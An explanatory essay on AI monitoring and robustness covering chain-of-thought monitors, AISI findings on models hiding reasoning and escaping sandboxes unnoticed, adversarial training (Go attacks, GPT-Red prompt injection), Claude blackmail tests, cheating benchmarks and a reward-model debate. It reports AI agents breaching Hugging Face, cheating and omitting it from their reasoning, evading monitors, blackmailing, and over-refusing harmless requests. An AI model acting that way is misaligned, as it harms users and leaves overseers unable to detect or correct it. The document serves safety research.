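OpenAI had automated monitors for its internal coding agents before the attack. They read each agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than reading actions and answers alone. For example, a command that copies a file may look routine, but the chain of thought may show that the agent is copying the file to get the answers to a test.

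These monitors had mostly covered coding work, not research tests such as the one in July. They were not monitoring the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, so their recall was irrelevant there. OpenAI has since extended the monitors to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every case in which a model can use tools. They check for signs of deception, cheating, sabotage, data theft and attempts to get around security.

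OpenAI now also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag, and it pages someone at any hour for the most serious alerts. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

In June, the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new rule, a serious alert stops the work unless someone can show that it is harmless. This protects against slow or hesitant reviewers, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. A person who spends 30 minutes on each alert can investigate 16 in an eight-hour shift, so the earlier stages have to reduce a huge volume of activity to a few dozen alerts a day. If those stages produce many more, staff will either pause a lot of legitimate research or start clearing alerts without investigating them properly.

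OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this judgement in hindsight, after improving its monitors' ability to recognise this type of behaviour. The result shows that existing technology could have detected the attack, but it is weaker evidence about the next incident, which may look different.

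### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model continuing to write down the important parts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, has found that this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

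One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. A model that can do more without written reasoning leaves a monitor less to read, although mathematics problems may not be a good guide to how much planning a harmful action would require.

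The researchers also told models to leave particular information out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following an explicit instruction, so the results measure their ability to hide information, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

In a third experiment, models were told to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

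The 45% figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape, which made up 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Stronger sandboxes may therefore make escapes easier to detect as well as harder to achieve, since an agent has to do more to get out and the monitor has more activity to check.

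Models may also misbehave without leaving an explanation. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it examined for cheating had tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it, so a monitor that relied on a stated intention to cheat would have missed those cases.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) nevertheless treats monitors as a core way to stop agents before they cause harm, since developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended. But a developer may not notice when a monitor gets worse. In the example with a billion outputs a day, suppose the first monitor's recall fell from 99% to 80%. It would miss 200 harmful outputs a day instead of ten, but the number of flags would fall by only 190 out of about a million. Reviewers would have almost the same amount of work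 and no reason to suspect a change. To detect the decline, the developer would have to keep testing the monitor with new harmful examples, including some from the latest models.

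## Can a model be made to behave well where nobody checks?

Spot checks and monitors help only when they examine a bad output and detect the problem. A robust model would produce fewer bad outputs, even on strange or hostile inputs and when nobody will read the result. Suppose an AI agent sorts a company's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to send the company's passwords to a stranger. A monitor might catch the agent following the instruction, but a robust agent would ignore it whether or not a monitor was running.

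Developers cannot train a model on every input it will meet, so a robust model has to *generalise*, carrying good behaviour learned on some inputs over to others. Some researchers try to achieve this by training a model on its own worst failures. Others teach models the reasons behind good conduct, or change the text used earlier in training.

### Which model needs to be robust?

The models that check the policy can also fail on unusual inputs. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, calls reward models, AI judges and similar tools *helpers*, and treats their weaknesses as more worrying than those of the policy itself. If someone tricks an otherwise well-behaved policy, the harm may be limited to that conversation, but if training rewards the policy for exploiting a flaw in its reward model, the exploit can spread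 to everything the policy does.

The danger depends on how developers use the helper. Training rewards a policy for fooling a reward model, but not for fooling a helper that developers use only for a final inspection. Some of the pressure to fool the helper returns if developers keep adjusting the training until the helper reports no problems.

### Paying people to find failures

*Adversarial training* is the most direct way to make either kind of model more robust. It repeats four steps:

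1. People or other models search for inputs that make the model fail.
2. A person, a program or an AI judge confirms each failure.
3. The developer trains the model to respond correctly to those inputs.
4. The search starts again on the new version.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tested this at Redwood Research on a filter for fiction. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A classifier then estimated how likely it was that a character was injured in the new sentence. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and tried again. The researchers treated every injury that got past the classifier as a catastrophe. Ordinary people can recognise an injury, so the difficulty was the number of outputs.

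The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages, mostly harmless. The researchers then added examples from three rounds of attack:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased such passages, which gave 12,514 more.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements to lower the score. This gave another 4,904.

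People labelled all of these examples. About 3,000 of those in the last group were injurious. Contractors needed 13 to 26 minutes to find each failure with the tool, so finding 3,000 at that rate would take 650 to 1,300 hours.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
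| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Failures became harder to find, and the ones that contractors found seemed milder. In one passage that fooled the original classifier, a character insists he is fine, and a friend points out that he has only one hand left. The worst of ten passages that fooled the final classifier only implies that a character's father has died. This comparison rests on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. When team members attacked the classifiers, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors did, partly because they tried different tricks.

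The failures never ran out. At $18 an hour, a contractor could still find one for about $8 worth of work.

Adversarial training also made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the original classifier already missed very little. The classifier's low miss rate came largely from a strict threshold. The system rejected any sentence that the classifier scored above roughly 0.2%, which threw out about a quarter of harmless passages. This did little damage because the generator could write another sentence. People liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. A filter that blocked a quarter of a coding agent's harmless actions would be much more disruptive.

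### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Ziegler and colleagues needed people to confirm every failure, but in the board game Go, the rules decide who has won, so a program can practise against itself for millions of games without human judgement. The best programs are also far stronger than any human player. Go therefore offers a way to test whether skill and plentiful feedback are enough to make a system robust.

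Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could find out how KataGo would respond to any position but had no access to KataGo's internal numbers.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. It won 99.9% of games against a version that chose moves without searching ahead, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. The researchers fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. They then trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time.

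This *cyclic attack* won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, with less than 14% of KataGo's training compute. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of games. Yet the adversary was weak enough at Go that amateurs could beat it. Human experts also learned the attack and used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs.

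Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, then trained new adversaries against each one.

| Defence | Games lost to earlier attacks | Games lost to a new attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice on positions from the cyclic attack | 0% | Up to 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | Up to 90% |
| A different kind of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

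KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary with 8% of the computing used for the defence, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring. Another adversary exploited a new weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at a moderate level of search.

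For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the process nine times. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final KataGo, with less than 5% as much training. The defence did make attacks harder, since this adversary's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched about eight times as many positions. However, the last adversary from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when KataGo searched far more positions than that.

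For the third defence, the researchers tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. They built a strong Go program around a *transformer*, the type behind most language models, and it also lost to cyclic attacks.

Most of the reliable new attacks were versions of the original ring. People could see through all the versions about equally easily, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, while finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Judging the games required no human feedback, so the limit was the supply of failures to learn from. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust.

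### Training one model to attack another

OpenAI has since used an AI attacker to supply failures on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker plants in a web page, email or other text to take control of an AI agent. Training the attacker model took roughly as much computing as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models.

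The training works as follows:

1. The system takes an ordinary task for an agent and selects something the agent will read that an outsider could have written.
2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing a password, and rewrites that text. It can test drafts on the defending model and see how the model reacts.
3. The defender continues its task with the final version in place.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal by permitted means. The defender earns one for resisting and completing its task.
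5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

As the defender improves, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker tended to repeat a few attacks, so the researchers used a varied group of defenders.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. In one example, a user asked an agent to write an agenda for a children's flag-football camp. GPT-Red planted an instruction in a search result, written to look like the agent's reasoning, to include a bank account for registration fees. The older GPT-5.1 put the account number in the agenda, while GPT-5.6 ignored the instruction. On a separate test of fake reasoning in chat messages, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%.

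GPT-Red also attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public hacking competition and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-5.6 did worse against the strongest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had left out of training, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The researchers say that some of their tests contain errors that prevent any model from scoring 100%. They also describe robustness as "far from solved".

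This training used very little human judgement per output. A program can often detect whether an agent has revealed a password or run a forbidden command, and AI judges handled less clear cases. People designed the system, inspected some of its attacks and wrote the competition attacks used as one of the tests.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports a similar gain from an attacker–defender game with a much smaller model. The success rates of three methods that adapted their attacks to the model fell from 45–62% to 7–25% after training.

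But a model trained this way learns to resist only the kinds of failure its attacker looks for. The GPT-5.6 agents that took part in the Hugging Face break-in were not following instructions that an outsider had planted.

### Perturbing a model's internal activity

In *latent adversarial training*, the researcher changes a model's internal activity directly until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the change. No one has to find a prompt that has the same effect, so the method can expose a model to many failures with little effort.

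A language model processes text in a series of layers. If h is the list of numbers that an early layer produces, the attack changes it to:

h′ = h + λv

Here v is a direction in which to push the numbers, and λ sets the strength of the push. Earlier methods looked for one v at a time, often to make the model give a particular harmful answer. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for 512 at once, to make the model fail in many different ways.

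For each direction, the researchers measured the change it caused at a later layer and averaged this over a set of harmful requests. They then chose directions to maximise the *nuclear norm* of these average changes, which grows when the changes are large and differ from one another. Two changes of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but only about 1.41 if they are identical. Some of these directions made the model comply through role-play, some through computer code and some in another language.

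The researchers trained the model to refuse harmful requests under all these pushes and penalised it for changing its answers to harmless ones. The table shows results before and after training. An automatic judge gave the harm scores, with higher scores for more harmful answers.

| Model | Average harm score over seven attacks | Harmless borderline requests refused | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
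| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 → 4.1 | 5.6% → 12.5% | 79.4% → 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 → 4.2 | 10.0% → 19.5% | 63.9% → 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 → 5.3 | 1.2% → 4.2% | 58.1% → 57.3% |

The variety of directions mattered more than their number. Training with the 64 most dissimilar directions protected Qwen as well as training with all 512, while training with a single direction left it more vulnerable.

The method needed no new human judgements. It used about 3,000 prompts from existing datasets, whose creators had already sorted them into harmful, harmless and borderline. Those labels were enough because refusal is the right answer to every harmful request. A developer who wanted to train an agent to handle company files carefully would have no such standard answer to use. The models were also small, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simple pushes explore only a limited region around a model's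 normal activity.

### Teaching principles and reasons

Adversarial training starts from known kinds of failure, whereas Anthropic has tried to teach Claude reasons it can apply in situations nobody prepared it for. Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed someone up to 96% of the time in tests that gave it the chance. Kutasov and colleagues found that training aimed mainly at chat conversations did little to prevent such behaviour when a model acted as an agent. In an experiment with a smaller model, the rate of such behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

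Training on examples of Claude behaving well in similar tests helped only modestly, leaving the rate of harmful behaviour at 15%. Better training data then reduced it to 3%, according to CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026). Explaining why an action was right worked better than showing the action alone.

Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma provides stronger evidence of generalisation, because the user faces the choice in these conversations, whereas Claude has to act in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that three million tokens of this advice improved behaviour as much as 84 million tokens of situations resembling the tests. A model could not have done well by memorising how to act in the tests, because the advice did not contain those answers.

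Every Claude model released from Haiku 4.5 until these results were published in May 2026 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. That is a large improvement, but Anthropic had described the test publicly the year before, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of it or recognised it. A perfect score is also weak evidence of how a model would respond to other kinds of temptation.

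As in Constitutional AI, people write the principles and a model writes most of the examples, so more training data does not require more human judgements.

### Changing what a model learns first

Anthropic attributes much of the blackmail to *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company thinks Claude picked up the behaviour from internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on its own survival.

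If stories can teach a model bad behaviour, stories about good behaviour might counteract it. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's values and on fiction about AI characters who behave admirably. The model's blackmail rate in a test fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents had nothing to do with that test.

In a related method called *model spec midtraining*, Anthropic adds a stage between pretraining and the later training on examples of good behaviour. This stage trains the model on varied artificial documents about its *model spec*, the written description of how it should behave. The later examples might fit several rules, and the documents are meant to make the model learn the intended one. A person has to write the spec, but nobody has to judge each document.

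Developers can also limit a model's abilities. Anthropic has studied a way to confine knowledge with dangerous uses to separate parts of a model during pretraining, so that the developer can switch those parts off. This could protect against some kinds of misuse even if the model's judgement failed. It would not stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, because that takes no specialist knowledge.

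### The cost in ordinary performance

Training a model to refuse requests for help with a poisoning also makes it more likely to refuse harmless questions that look similar, such as which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. After Chen and colleagues' training, refusals of harmless borderline requests roughly doubled for Qwen and Llama and more than tripled for Mistral. Llama refused even more of these requests, 38%, after an earlier form of latent adversarial training.

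FAR.AI's essay calls this kind of loss a *robustness tax* and gives examples from image recognition. On one set of face photographs, adding a defence reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 99.4% to 94%, so the system made about ten times as many mistakes. On a harder set, one of the best defended systems of 2022 was only as accurate on ordinary images as undefended systems had been four years earlier. In 2023, before the recent work on language models, the essay gave subjective estimates of a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI arrived and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

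The tax varies. Ziegler and colleagues could use a very cautious filter because discarding a sentence did so little harm. GPT-Red rewards the defender only if it finishes its original task, so it cannot succeed by refusing to do anything. Developers also have to decide how much training to devote to attacks that most users will never make. Tseng and colleagues devoted 18% of KataGo's training games to its adversary, while KataGo's own developers used at most a few tenths of a per cent for their defence, because they cared more about the program's general strength.

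### How can anyone tell whether a model is robust?

Confirming that a model is robust takes many human checks, even though robustness is meant to reduce the need for them. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 ordinary passages at least twice each, which would take about 1,700 hours at 30 seconds per label. The best classifiers missed two injuries and the worst missed three, so even this much labeling was not enough to tell which was more reliable.

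Attacking the model finds failures faster than reading ordinary outputs, but what it finds depends on the attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026), which tests defences against prompt injection, points out that an attacker can always adapt to a defence after the developer deploys it. In its tests, the most robust systems restricted where the information an agent acts on could come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A web page, for example, could not supply the address for a payment.

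Current models behave very differently even on tests without an attacker. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios in which an agent can cheat on its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

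The best model would cheat about 80 times in 10,000 such runs, and the worst about 6,280 times. Gray Swan argues that even low rates add up, because agents get many chances to cheat each day in ordinary work. It says developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%", according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

The tracker shows a similar spread for prompt injection. Within 15 attempts, attackers took control of Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Models with publicly available weights generally did worse than closed ones, and their own behaviour matters more because anyone can run them without the original developer's monitors.

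Cheating rates can vary widely depending on the tasks tested. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a test called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 again did well, cheating 11% of the time. That is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test, but the next most honest model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 somewhat older models, the rates run from 0% to only 13.9%. A low score on one test is therefore weak evidence about how often a model will cheat at a company's own work.

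These tests can also miss cheating. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in long records of agents' work, and treats the rates it finds as minimums. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that reinforcement learning may inadvertently teach models to hide their cheating from monitors. If that happens, a model's measured rate of cheating could fall even though it cheats as often as before.

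## Would cheaper feedback make robustness unnecessary?

If human judgements were cheap enough, developers might not need robust reward models, because people could correct each new exploit soon after the policy found it. Researchers have argued about this since 2023, when Adam Gleave of FAR.AI published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum replied that Gleave was describing a problem of sample efficiency. On this view, a fragile reward model at worst forces the developer to buy more judgements.

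The answer affects which research is worth doing. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a lot of past work on alignment is necessary only if RLHF is "prohibitively sample-inefficient".

### Why a fragile helper might be dangerous

Most plans for aligning an AI system use helper models to train or check it. Gleave argues that these plans fail if the system can exploit its helpers, and that all current helpers are exploitable. The essay subjectively rates five kinds of plan by how able and how motivated the main system would be to exploit its helpers.

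| Use of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted judging, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of recorded examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation extended by self-questioning | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tool | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Unlike a policy trained by RLHF, one trained by imitation isn't rewarded for fooling its helper, but its ability levels off at about that of the people it copies. In the fourth plan, a model trained by imitation answers harder questions by asking copies of itself smaller ones. It has an incentive to avoid questions that would make a copy fail, though an error in one answer could spread to the others.

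The essay accepts that people can correct a reward model during online training, but warns that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them. A policy needed 200 training steps to exploit Ye and Benton's score-only proxy. At the pace of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, that would take less than four hours. If reviewers needed a day, the developer would have to pause training or let the policy practise the exploit until they finished.

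An exploit can also fool the people giving feedback. The essay mentions a system that learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. More judgements from the people it fooled would have reinforced the mistake.

Gleave counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit the system to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar, since a system could meet it and still be tricked into giving away 10% more in a trade. Gleave also estimates a 45% chance that robustness will be solved only after transformative AI arrives. In that case, developers would have to train the first transformative system using helper systems that aren't robust.

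### The reply: the reward model only has to be right locally

The commenter agrees that enough optimisation will defeat any current reward model, but doesn't think a developer needs to optimise that hard against any one version. Suppose a reward model overrates long summaries and would also give gibberish a high score. The policy starts writing longer summaries, people rate them lower, and the developer updates the reward model. The updated model may still overrate gibberish, but this does no harm as long as the policy isn't producing any. Each round of judgements allows a little more training before another round is needed.

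The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about the kinds of output the current policy produces. The drift penalty helps by slowing the policy's shift away from those outputs. The commenter describes RLHF as already "pretty fault tolerant", because a weaker reward model makes it less efficient but doesn't make it collapse. People still have to be hard to fool, but the commenter considers that a different problem.

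Gleave largely accepted this in a later exchange, at least for ordinary RLHF with repeated human feedback. He wrote that the worst likely result was a policy that kept moving from one exploit to another, which would be useless but probably not very dangerous. He still thought the number of judgements required could be enormous. He also doubted that the reply would hold for tasks too complex for people to judge, because people could not correct the policy there.

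The commenter also pointed out that some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, leaving no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would become implicit rather than disappear, and he suggested studying it the way Gao and colleagues had studied over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* did so in 2024 and found that quality followed the same curve, which supports his view.

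### Does the number of corrections grow linearly or exponentially?

Gleave worries that people might have to correct most exploits one at a time. Suppose there are 20 features that can wrongly raise an output's score, such as flattery, unnecessary length or a confident tone, and that a policy can use them in any combination. If one correction teaches the reward model to ignore a feature wherever it appears, 20 corrections are enough, and at five minutes each they would take 100 minutes. If each correction fixes only one combination, about a million are needed, which would take 44 person-years. With 30 features, it would take about 45,000 person-years.

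Gleave says that at that point the developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly. The commenter replies that a policy will never try most of the combinations, so nobody has to correct them.

Two formulas from earlier work on over-optimisation lead to opposite answers, depending on when people supply the labels. In Aouad and colleagues' formula for comparisons chosen in advance, the best achievable improvement grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The number of labels needed for an improvement of size r therefore grows roughly as exp(r²), which is faster than exponential.

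Gao and colleagues' formula for online training is more favourable. For k stages of fresh labels and a distance d from the starting model, it can be written as:

R(d) = d(α − β log(d/k))

If the developer doubles the number of stages whenever the distance doubles, d/k stays the same and the improvement doubles. The number of labels then grows only in proportion to the improvement, as the commenter's argument requires. But this relies on the untested assumption that α and β are the same at every stage. Gleave's objection is, in effect, that they would get worse as the policy moved into unfamiliar territory.

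Experiments since 2023 support parts of both positions. DeepMind's tenfold saving came from collecting labels online, as the commenter would expect, although a simulator supplied the labels. In Go, *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that defences stopped the known attacks but "qualitatively new" attacks defeated those defences. That looks like correcting one combination at a time. However, the new attackers could search for any weakness, which is a harder test than staying accurate about one policy's current outputs.

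Gleave doubts that this difference is large enough. He argues that RLHF is already an implicit kind of adversarial training, since the policy finds exploits and people correct them. Deliberate adversarial training leaves models vulnerable, and he sees no reason for the implicit kind to do better. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues also argue in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a model needs more examples to handle hostile inputs than ordinary ones. But needing more data is compatible with either kind of growth.

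Larger models may learn more from each correction. A member of the team behind Redwood Research's injury filter said that 4,900 labels of the hardest kind were not many for a model with 304 million parameters, and expected much bigger models to learn far more from each label. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) provides some support. Among models trained on attacks, the larger ones were clearly more robust, but size made little difference among models trained only on ordinary data. This suggests that larger models benefit more from corrections but still need them. The attacks were simple, such as adding a few tokens to a spam email.

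*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) tested the idea on reward models. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy to find poor, unusual answers that a reward model scored highly. The policy reliably found such answers even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters, so size alone had not removed the weakness. Adding these answers to the reward model's training data made RLHF more stable and effective. Because the search was automatic, a developer could correct many exploits without waiting for people to find them. This makes the commenter's approach cheaper, but it does so by making the reward model more robust, which is what Gleave wanted.

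### Is feedback drawing out an ability or teaching a new one?

The commenter is confident partly because RLHF works well now and larger models seem to need fewer judgements. Gleave thinks this trend could end when developers want abilities that a model did not acquire in pretraining.

If a model can already do a task, feedback only has to show it which task people want, as probably happened with GPT-4o-mini in Mallen and Belrose's experiment. Gleave accepts that this kind of training may become even more efficient, but he expects what the model already knows to limit the results. A developer who wants performance well beyond that of the best humans would therefore have to train for much longer. Fresh human judgements for all that training would be too expensive, so the developer would rely on a reward model, and the policy would exploit it.

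He finds this more convincing than a second possibility, in which pretraining has already produced a model with harmful aims. A little RLHF would not remove them. Reinforcement learning for around 10% as many steps as pretraining might remove them if the rewards were accurate, but the policy would start exploiting a fragile reward model long before then.

The commenter doubts that developers will need to teach many new abilities this way. A model probably has to be smarter than human writers to predict their writing well enough. Drawing out what it has already learned could therefore be enough to reach superhuman performance.

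DeepSeek used reward models only briefly when it trained R1, which fits Gleave's prediction. But the much longer R1-Zero run relied on a program to check the answers. Where programs can do this, developers can train new abilities without the expense that worries Gleave. His argument is stronger for tasks such as writing or research planning, which have no answer key.

Ye and Benton studied two tasks of that kind. Even with their savings on feedback, matching the results of direct training on stories took around 50,000 reviews, or 25 person-years if each took a human expert an hour. A company could afford that for one valuable task, but probably not for hundreds. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the improvement was a new ability.

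Gleave expects commercial pressure to make this worse. If RLHF is too expensive for a task, companies will still want a system that does it and may train one on a cheaper, less reliable signal. The commenter sees a different pressure. A policy that exploits its reward model does poor work, which gives its developer a reason to buy better feedback. Both pressures were present in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, since users' reactions first favoured its release and then forced its withdrawal.

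Another forum commenter imagined the opposite extreme, an AI that learns as efficiently as a human child. A company raising a virtual copy of the mathematician John von Neumann from the age of five could afford the equivalent of a hundred teachers for him. Even these teachers might struggle once he grew up and his advice became too difficult to check.

### Does correcting an exploit remove it?

Suppose a policy exploits its reward model for a thousand training steps before people notice and correct it. The commenter thinks the main harm is a thousand wasted steps. Such exploits don't require a clever model, so they should appear early, and occasionally rewarding them should have little effect on the policy's behavior elsewhere.

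Gleave is less sure. He pictures training as a path through possible programs. If training rewards only good behaviour, a harmless model may stay harmless as it becomes more capable. But one period of rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen some part of the model that works against its developers. When people later penalise the bad behaviour they can see, training might remove that part or make it better at fooling them.

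He first called this his central concern but later said it mattered less to his overall view. He would still worry about a fragile helper even if the developer restarted the policy from scratch after every correction to remove any trace of earlier exploits.

Training can hide a fault instead of correcting it. As Gleave's essay notes, Papernot and others found in 2017 that training networks to resist small changes to their inputs could defeat the usual methods of attack while leaving the networks vulnerable to attacks developed on a different model. The networks were not planning to deceive anyone, so this finding does not show that a policy would learn to conceal its aims.

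After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found cheating that had been rewarded and had become more common during training. This is evidence that rewarding exploits can do more than waste computing. The versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested also became more sensitive to their grader's supposed preferences during training.

Neither case directly tests the commenter's claim, which is about exploits that people correct during training. Nobody had corrected the cheating in OpenAI's runs, and more human feedback might have stopped it early, as the commenter would predict. The evidence of concealment is also indirect. The UK's AI Security Institute found that models often left cheating out of their written reasoning, but it did not establish whether earlier corrections had taught them to omit it.

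### High-stakes failures need a different standard

The commenter's argument assumes a low-stakes setting, where no single mistake would be disastrous. When stakes are high, the commenter agrees more with Gleave and supports adversarial training and other work on robustness.

A reward model that never gave a decent score to a very bad output would be enough to prevent these failures, because the developer could use it to block such outputs before they took effect. It would have to be right about outputs the policy had never produced, far more than the commenter asks of a reward model in ordinary training. It would also have to stay reliable if the policy tried to collude with it or seize control of the system that delivers its scores.

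A system can be robust to catastrophes without being robust to everything. In an example from Gleave's essay, a self-driving car receives a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. Because of a flaw in the reward model, it also receives 3 for repeatedly circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to annoy the passengers, but not to make crashing earn a higher reward than driving safely.

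### Training that tolerates exploitable parts

Gleave thinks full robustness is probably unachievable and is more interested in *fault-tolerant alignment*, methods that still work when some of their models are exploitable. The essay compares this to computer security, where a company can fix flaws in its programs and also limit each program's permissions so that a flaw does less damage.

One such measure is to keep the policy away from its helpers. If a helper only audits the finished model, the policy should not be able to query it, and the developer should not use the audit results in training. Few companies would keep to these restrictions after a bad audit, because doing so could mean discarding an expensive model.

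Developers can also use several different kinds of helpers, so that at least one is likely to raise a warning. Averaging similar models is less useful, because exploits often work on more than one of them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models built on the same pretraining data are less diverse, which makes them more likely to share blind spots.

The proposal that most directly addresses the dispute is a *rollback procedure*, which Gleave described in the comments:

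1. Save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint.
2. Train the policy against the current reward model for a while.
3. Have people judge the resulting outputs, and update the reward model.
4. Discard the newly trained policy, return to the checkpoint and train again with the updated reward model.
5. Repeat until people approve of the result, then save a new checkpoint.

In ordinary online training, a policy that has learned an exploit keeps training, and later rewards have to undo what it learned. With rollback, the developer keeps only what the policy learned from a reward model that already reflects people's corrections. An exploit can therefore work on the reward model once, as long as the same exploit doesn't work again.

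Gleave expected rollback to need many more judgements than ordinary RLHF. Suppose a developer divides training into ten stages and collects 500 judgements in each. At five minutes per judgement, ordinary online training would take about 417 hours of human time. If every stage needed three attempts before people approved the result, rollback would take 1,250 hours and three times as much computing. Training might never finish if exploits had to be corrected one combination at a time.

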